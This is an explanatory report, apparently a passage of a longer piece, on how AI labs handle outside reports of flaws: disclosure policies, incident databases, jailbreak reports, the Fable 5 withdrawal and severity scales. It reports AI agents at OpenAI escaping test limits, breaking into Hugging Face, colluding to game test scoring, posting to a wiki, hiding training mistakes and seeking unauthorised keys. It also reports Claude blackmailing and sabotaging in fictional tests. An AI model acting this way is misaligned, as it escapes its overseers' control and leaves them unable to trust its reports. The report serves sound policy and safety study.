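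A better score on the same kind of photographs also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes elsewhere, because the companies knew what sort of test they had failed and could have concentrated on similar faces. A stronger experiment would have tested all five companies at the start, publicly named some of them, chosen at random, and used new photographs the second time.

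## How have AI labs responded to outside findings so far?

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii before publishing them. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product today may find no public way to report it to the company. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for ways to report security flaws to 264 companies that sell AI models, AI applications or tools for building them. They found no public channel, not even an email address, for 96 of the companies (36%).

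Only 8% of the companies that make models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms. Among the model makers, 48% had policies that mentioned AI flaws or AI products, compared with 18% of all the companies.

### Which reports the companies accept

Forty-eight companies mentioned AI in their policies, and the table shows how often those policies accepted or refused the main kinds of report. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Model extraction means copying all or part of a model by sending it many queries.

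| Kind of report | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The companies were most willing to accept reports about threats to data and to their own intellectual property, and much less willing to accept reports about a model's answers. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports about such problems.

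Eight companies said the reports they excluded had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Google wrote that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible". OpenAI wrote that flaws in models are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

Google's point about the user's own session makes sense if the only concern is whether one customer can reach another's account, but much less so when the user wants help with a weapon, because the people in danger are not using the product. The argument about feasibility is stronger, because a company could spend a lot of money paying for every new jailbreak and still have a model that people could jailbreak.

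Companies that won't pay for a report may still read it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their main programmes but gave people another way to report them, such as a form or a separate email address. A policy can also cover AI without mentioning it. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, had a policy that never mentioned AI, but it patched and published an advisory for a flaw that let an attacker run commands through the tool's AI agent.

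In the first eight months of 2025, more than 15 companies revised what their policies said about AI, and seven of them addressed AI flaws for the first time. The 18% figure is therefore probably too low by now.

### What the incident databases record

A policy shows only what a company has offered to do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what companies did after something went wrong, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures. In March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. Its editors had tagged 163 of the reports, from 48 incidents, as responses, which they define as public, official statements from whoever made or used the system.

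Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not fit that definition. Many described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist's question, often by blaming a supplier or the user.

That leaves about five official responses. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was Google's statement that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical pictures, after it had generated images of racially diverse Nazis. The failures were already public, so the companies could hardly deny them. They promised to improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

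Companies may be more forthcoming than the database suggests. Its editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and they rely largely on English-language news reports that people submit. A company could publish a careful account of a failure, and the database could still miss it.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied more cases in less depth. They used a language model to extract and classify the responses to 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry. They found some response in 71% of the articles. This is far more than Richards and colleagues found, mainly because Popchanovska and colleagues counted responses by anyone, including courts, police and regulators. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34 to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database.

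Their denial category covers companies that publicly reject responsibility, say that no harm occurred or refuse to act, and companies that reportedly stalled or hid a harm they knew about. Air Canada, for example, denied responsibility when a customer complained that its website chatbot had given him the wrong refund policy. The airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

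Denial accounts for 288 of the 23,994 labels, or 1.2%. Most entries have several labels, so the share of entries that include a denial is higher, at 3.3 to 4.4%. This is still surprisingly low, given that AECL, Volkswagen and Boeing all denied outside findings.

The low share probably has a lot to do with what newspapers cover. They report lawsuits and announced investigations, but usually not unanswered emails, so there is no article to classify. The language model found no response in 2,803 articles, and those entries received no label. Some of them did not describe an AI incident. But if one in ten involved a stalling company, counting those cases would almost double the number of denials.

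The labels are also rough. The language model was given the category names without their definitions, and it applied the denial label to an executive who had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." An announced fix counts the same as a completed one. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their figures describe what the media reported, not whether the responses worked.

Neither study can show how often labs fix flaws that researchers report, because both include incidents, such as deepfake scams, in which nobody had reported a flaw to the company beforehand. Individual cases are more informative about this, though there are few of them and the accounts often come from people involved.

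### Reports that went unanswered

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI). A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. SpaceXAI's bounty terms exclude problems with its models and direct people to a safety email address, which Barton-Cooper used. The report contained screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the only reply was automated.

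This is the reporter's own account, and xAI may have fixed the flaw without replying, as some of the Dutch municipalities did. But without a reply, Barton-Cooper could not know whether the company had read the message, let alone whether there was a fix to test.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this was xAI's reason. Ignoring a report would also be poor legal protection, since the automated reply shows the message arrived.

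Google doesn't offer an email address for reporting jailbreaks. It expects people to use the reporting tools in its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". It gave no acknowledgement and had nowhere to explain how a jailbreak worked. The other was a form for illegal content, with a warning that filling it in did not guarantee any action. These tools may be adequate for a user reporting one bad answer, but they are of little use to a researcher who has found a method that produces hundreds.

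Piao and colleagues describe a case from before chatbots were widespread. Boucher and colleagues reported a single weakness that affected several companies' language-processing systems, but they received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

Having contacts at the labs helps only up to a point. Adam Gleave, Barton-Cooper's co-author, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. The labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Boeing and IOActive also argued over severity and had no common scale to settle the dispute. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a published scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale could at least make clear what a disagreement is about.

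Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model after the US government forced it to withdraw the model temporarily. Anyone can use the channel without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other labs about the same jailbreak. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks is still confidential and open only to people the company accepts.

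Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why one programme is open and the other closed. The timing supports their conclusion, but another possible reason is that a published cyber jailbreak may help defenders prepare, whereas hardly anyone needs to see a working method for getting weapon instructions. That would justify keeping the method secret, but not withholding every fact about the report and the repair.

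Some people may never report a flaw because they fear the consequences for themselves. Testing whether a model will give harmful answers can break the lab's usage rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI include some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that do not. But a researcher may reasonably doubt that safe harbour covers jailbreaks when the same policy excludes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that frustrated researchers may publish everything at once, and cite a researcher who recently did so with six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

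### Changes to ChatGPT after complaints

Italy's data protection authority got a much faster response than Barton-Cooper did. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, the authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations. The authority continued its investigation.

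OpenAI said throughout the block that it believed it was complying with European data protection law. Fiat Chrysler had likewise recalled the Jeeps without admitting a defect.

The block also shows that a lab, unlike a carmaker, can withdraw its product from a whole country without having to find any owners. OpenAI could restore access the same way. Withdrawal contains a hazard quickly, but everyone in the country loses the service, including people who were using it safely.

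Individual complainants have had less clear results. ChatGPT wrongly said that a Norwegian man had been convicted of murdering two of his children. He complained to Norway's data protection authority with help from the digital rights group noyb. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to search current news articles when looking for information. That may produce a correct answer about this man, but the underlying model might still make the accusation without a search. Popchanovska and colleagues record no decision or fine in the case.

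It can also be hard to connect a change with a particular finding. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as vulnerable teenagers and received detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders. A news article about the study reported that OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT handled personal problems and adding reminders to take breaks, but presented these changes as a response to wider criticism of how ChatGPT treated people in distress. The study may have added to the pressure on OpenAI without prompting the changes. Reminders to take a break also wouldn't stop ChatGPT from giving the answers the testers received.

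### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of a lab examined AI agents that were not available to the public. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped the limits OpenAI had set, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to a limited amount of private data. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month and called it the most severe event of its kind that its models had caused.

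METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responded by urging companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices. They had planned to stay two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied fuller records. The team learned only on the third visit that it had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the agents' messages.

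METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

This differed from OpenAI's earlier account in July. According to The Decoder's summary of that account, the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. The difference matters because locking the answers away may be enough to stop agents from stealing them, but to stop agents from fooling the scoring system, a lab also has to protect that system and the records it uses.

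OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates METR could examine and excluded from the scope earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had included more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

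METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. Its dependence on companies' willingness to let it in may be a more serious concern. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and says this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its findings. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, because no small team could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time available.

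Even so, METR got far more access than Boeing gave IOActive. Santamarta never learned which version of the 787's software Boeing had tested, while METR received about 1,300 transcripts and could ask OpenAI's staff what they meant. But METR's position was weaker than that of the NTSB, which investigates air accidents in America. The NTSB does not need a manufacturer's permission to examine a crash, and the manufacturer cannot edit its report.

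METR did not check OpenAI's repairs, so its work does not meet the fourth test of a genuine fix. That work helps establish what the agents did, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the agents could not do it again. METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and did not try to confirm the report's claims.

### The posts that OpenAI had not disclosed

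On 4 September, nine days after METR's report came out, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another episode. They had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The team reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

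The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. It promised that within weeks it would publish rules for disclosing such behaviour.

OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to people, property or the environment. But these reports go to regulators, and the wiki incident, which involved 17,000 posts on an abandoned wiki, fits neither category well.

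OpenAI therefore had a fair point about the missing standard, but it could have told the public about the posts without one. As with GM and OnStar, the company stayed silent and outsiders learned what had happened from someone else's publication. The stakes were much lower on the wiki, but the posts were still evidence that OpenAI's agents could act on websites where they should not have, and other labs could have used them to check their own systems.

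The researchers could find the posts only because the agents had left them on a public site that kept its edit history. If the agents had written to a private server, the public might have depended entirely on OpenAI to reveal them.

### Six more incidents and a new timetable

OpenAI published its rules on 16 September, along with reports on six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes during training, looked for access keys they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites. In one case, agents again used an internal system to exchange messages between separate training tasks. The table separates these reports from outsiders' findings.

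| Episode | Who made it public | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | METR examined the agents' behaviour but not the repairs |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers | The researchers reconstructed the posts from the edit history |
| Six further incidents | OpenAI | None announced with the reports |

OpenAI deserves some credit for the six reports, because outsiders could not have seen most of the behaviour. But the company chose which incidents to publish, and nobody outside can tell how many it left out. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* dates the incidents to the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about 11 months before publication.

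Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI should disclose a case that is ready within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it is still investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company has wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

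Six business days is fast compared with the ten working days device makers have to report a correction to the FDA. OpenAI, however, has promised to tell the public. If OpenAI had applied these targets to the earliest of the six incidents, and the incident had needed only a minor investigation, the public would probably have known about it before the end of 2025.

The deadlines may not apply to the cases that matter most, though. OpenAI says the slower track, which has no 6- or 12-day target, will generally be for complex cases involving third parties. The two episodes that put OpenAI under pressure to create the process, the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts, both involved third parties and could have ended up on that track. Some delay is reasonable, since a victim may need time to secure its systems before attackers learn how somebody got in. But OpenAI decides which track a case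 belongs on, much as a carmaker usually decides when it has found a safety defect.

The process Fried and Sabin describe also begins with an employee, so it alone would not have given the Nightingale Collective a deadline for an answer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company hoped its disclosures would help inform shared standards and regulation.

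OpenAI attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and to its models improving faster than it expected. Many security specialists put more weight on the controls and say basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents. If they are right, OpenAI can fix part of the problem with ordinary security work, without first changing how its models behave.

Besides publishing reports, OpenAI says it delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. Delaying work in a competitive market is more convincing than a promise, but OpenAI itself decided that the protections were good enough for release.

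OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. METR had relied on such reasoning to work out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) argued that the company was putting performance and profit first, and that its changes would make similar investigations harder. He called for mandatory independent audits and gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer his questions. Even an auditor with a legal right to every transcript would have trouble establishing an agent's motives if the transcripts no longer revealed them.

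## Can a flaw in an AI model be fixed the way a product defect is?

METR did not check OpenAI's repairs, and doing so would have been harder than checking the Jeep's. Miller and Valasek only had to scan the Jeep's radio again to see that the update had blocked its open ports. A port either accepts messages from strangers or it doesn't, it behaves the same way every time, and Fiat Chrysler agreed that the Jeep's open ports should be closed. With a model that sometimes gives dangerous advice, the danger is a matter of degree, the answer to the same prompt can vary, and the developer and outside testers may disagree about what the model should say.

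AI products also contain ordinary software, which labs can repair as they would any other software. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. By combining them with an attack on the model, CAISI could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the problem within one business day.

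Strengthening OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took months. From May to August that year, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) searched for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and the institute tried again. This process produced more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, but was apparently still possible. This work is not strictly comparable to CAISI's, because UK AISI was looking for every weakness it could find, while CAISI had reported one chain of attack.

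### What a lab can change

The system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message, are the quickest thing to change. OpenAI keeps its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation there, partly so it can update them quickly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But new instructions don't change the model itself, so the unwanted behaviour can return wherever they are missing. OpenAI had used extra cautious instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 so that it wouldn't need them, and the flagship version scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The two tied on a measure that also required the model to finish the task correctly.

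A lab can also add a filter, usually a smaller AI system called a classifier, which checks what the user types, what the model writes or the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this after Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and those go to a less capable model instead. It doesn't change Fable 5 itself, so anyone who gets past it reaches the same model as before.

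Further training, which changes the model itself or adds a small trained component to it, can affect unrelated abilities. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested such a component, called a prefix, on small Llama models. On one model, the prefix cut the rate of toxic output from 92.5% to 18.3%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed (45.7% to 45.1%), but its score on the test's computer security questions fell from 60% to 56%. That drop could be due to chance, because those questions are a small part of the test.

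Withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did in Italy, deals with every flaw, including those nobody has found. The government's order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

These measures work best when the lab runs the model on its own servers. A repair then reaches every user at once, whereas some Jeeps still lacked the update after two years. But hosting the model also makes it unusually easy for the lab to repair a flaw, or later undo the repair, without telling anyone. A researcher who retries a jailbreak and gets a refusal may not know whether the lab has repaired the flaw or switched to another version of the model.

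Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. They can release a safer version later but cannot recall the copies people already have. Unlike Jeep owners, who had good reason to install their update, someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the old version. Filters don't help much either, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

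### Who decides what is correct

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a flaw found by Amazon was. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It described the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 normally refused only out of caution. The government took Amazon's finding seriously enough to impose export controls. Two weeks later the severity was still contested, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

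The rules for Fable 5 help explain why a specification is so hard to write. Anthropic wants the model to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but is much less concerned about those they can. The right answer to a request can therefore change when a competitor releases a new model. It can also depend on who is asking, because a hired tester and a criminal may type the same words.

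As with AI models, it can be unclear exactly how a car should behave. NHTSA and Tesla never had an exact definition of how firmly Autopilot should respond to a distracted driver. But NHTSA could investigate and press for a recall, whereas an AI lab often writes the rules for its own model and then judges whether the model follows them.

### A rate instead of a yes or no

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a repair. Someone who retests it once will almost certainly conclude that the flaw is fixed. An attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

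Labs do measure some behaviour this way. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counted how many broke its rules. It estimated 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. It also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and judged that the model still met its safety bar. That may well be reasonable for a small increase, but OpenAI set the bar itself.

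### Flaws that several companies share

When NHTSA investigated the Jeep, it could ask Harman which other carmakers had bought its radios. No one has a similar list of the AI models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no supplier, probably because they train their models in similar ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

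When an attack works on several labs' models, a fix at one lab doesn't protect the others, and publishing the attack after that fix could put the other labs' users at risk. The labs can share examples of the attack, but each has to train and test its own defence. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects.

### Can a few examples fix a whole class?

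Google doubts that jailbreak reports lead to quick repairs. It told researchers that a bounty programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs these reports to the feedback tools in Google's products, which record the context and model version that Google's staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

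The best evidence for their reply comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested defences against six kinds of jailbreak, giving them one successful example of each. A language model then attempted up to 1,000 imitations of each kind. The strongest defence was a filter trained on these imitations and on harmless requests. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the filter had the full set.

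The filter hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, but its training had included requests from the same collection that Peng and colleagues used to test it. The researchers had also prepared the altered attacks in advance. They acknowledge that real attackers could study the new filter and look for a way around it, and that quick repairs may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm.

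Evidence, some of it from Anthropic, also supports Google's position. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced the failure rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%.

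Training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original tests and better on a wider assessment. A narrow repair can remove the symptom the test measures but leave the cause, making the lab less likely to notice the problem. Anthropic's alignment blog has since described new simulations in which frontier models altered records and hid a code change.

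However, blackmail by an agent is a broader problem than a particular jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a specific jailbreak, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view. Anthropic also built its new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks.

Google's claim is better supported if it means that no quick fix will end jailbreaking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, yet the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. CNAS reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences. Three months later, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

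None of this justifies making jailbreaks hard to report. Long-term training may take months. A filter can protect people in the meantime, but the lab needs reported examples to build one.

### Testing a repair on unseen prompts

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and writes 200 prompts that use it. The researcher sends 100 to the lab and keeps the other 100 secret. The lab builds a filter and announces that the filter stops 99 of the 100 reported prompts. The researcher then runs three tests, with the hypothetical results below.

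| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 reported prompts | 100 harmful answers | 1 harmful answer |
| 100 unseen variants | 95 harmful answers | 30 harmful answers |
| 1,000 similar but harmless requests | 20 refusals | 60 refusals |

The lab's announcement is true but gives a poor idea of the remaining danger. Assuming each attempt is independent, if 1% of prompts got through, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 10% chance of success. If 30% got through, the chance would be 97%. Even if the filter had done as well on the variants as the one Peng and colleagues built, about six would have got through, and ten attempts would succeed nearly half the time. Monitoring can make up for some of the filter's weakness, because repeated attempts may get the attacker's account banned.

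The harmless requests matter because a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score on the other two tests. *PatchBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to repairs that alter a model's internal activity. It starts from 400 jailbreaks that its researchers confirmed by hand, then checks whether a repair also stops closely related harmful prompts without affecting similar harmless ones.

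If the researcher now sends the lab the 30 prompts that still work, the lab can block those too, making them useless as a test. Someone has to write new ones for each round. This is why Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) allows it to withhold some attack prompts and use them to check whether developers have fixed the broader problem. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says it will still try to give developers representative examples they can reproduce.

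A repair should be tested on prompts withheld from the lab, because a repair that works only on prompts the lab has seen won't stop an attacker who writes a new one. The withheld prompts should be further examples of the weakness in the report. Concealing a second weakness and then failing the lab for missing it would be unfair, and dangerous to users.

Fable 5's new filter did get an outside check. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is better than an assurance from Anthropic alone, but the company's announcement gives a success rate only for the technique Amazon reported. Users would learn more from a success rate for unseen variants of it.

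### Two kinds of flaw and a 60-day limit

Transluce's deadline depends on the kind of flaw. Its policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific, feasible fix. This definition covers conventional software flaws and a small number of severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. For these vulnerabilities, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It can agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem.

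Most other problems with a model's conduct, including flattery, manipulation and bad responses to people in mental distress, count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer of these flaws before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. Publishing that a chatbot flatters its users gives attackers very little they can use, and it could help customers choose a different product.

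The division makes sense for most flaws but fits poorly when nobody knows how to fix a dangerous jailbreak. Such a jailbreak fails the third condition, even though the policy names universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. If Transluce applied the condition strictly, the 60-day limit would not cover some of the worst cases. A deadline can't make a fix possible, though, and publishing the method could cause serious harm. Whether or not the limit applies, Transluce can withhold dangerous details, and its policy cites downloadable model weights as a particular reason to do so. It could still tell the public that the danger exists.

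### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic is drafting with other companies, treats the lack of a fix as a reason for more concern. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
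- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

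Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, even though the model would do the same thing, because every security scanner can already detect Log4Shell.

Amazon's finding would probably have scored very low under that rule, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same work. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic proposed the scale while disputing how dangerous the finding was, so it had an interest in the outcome. Someone other than the affected lab would need to assign the score for it to settle such a dispute.

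Under the fourth question, a jailbreak scores zero for availability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if anybody can look it up. This is a fair description of the immediate danger. But a researcher who publishes a flaw after a lab has ignored the report makes it officially more severe, and until then the lab can cite the low score as its reason for not hurrying. CNAS also includes availability in its own proposed scale, along with the range of requests a jailbreak works on, the harm it makes possible, and whether it keeps working through long conversations and extended work by an agent.

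## Who can make an AI lab fix a flaw?

A severity score can help a lab decide which flaw to fix first, but it doesn't oblige the lab to fix any. Older manufacturers usually gave in when somebody could block their sales, order a correction or retest the product. Frontier labs face such pressure very unevenly. In October 2025, xAI sent only an automated reply to a report that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. Eight months later, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

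### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the government heard about their report.

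Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

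Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the finding.

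Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. On 26 June, officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained its new classifier, researchers from CAISI tested it, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let it test the repairs independently. At the same time, Anthropic opened its public channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the bounty platform HackerOne, and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The HackerOne channel pays nothing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

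The Fable 5 fix did better on the four tests of a genuine fix than most of the fixes to cars, pumps and aircraft. The classifier blocked the reported technique and protected every user at once, Anthropic announced it, and a government body checked it. An outside finding led to all this within three weeks. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so its reports get more attention than a stranger's.

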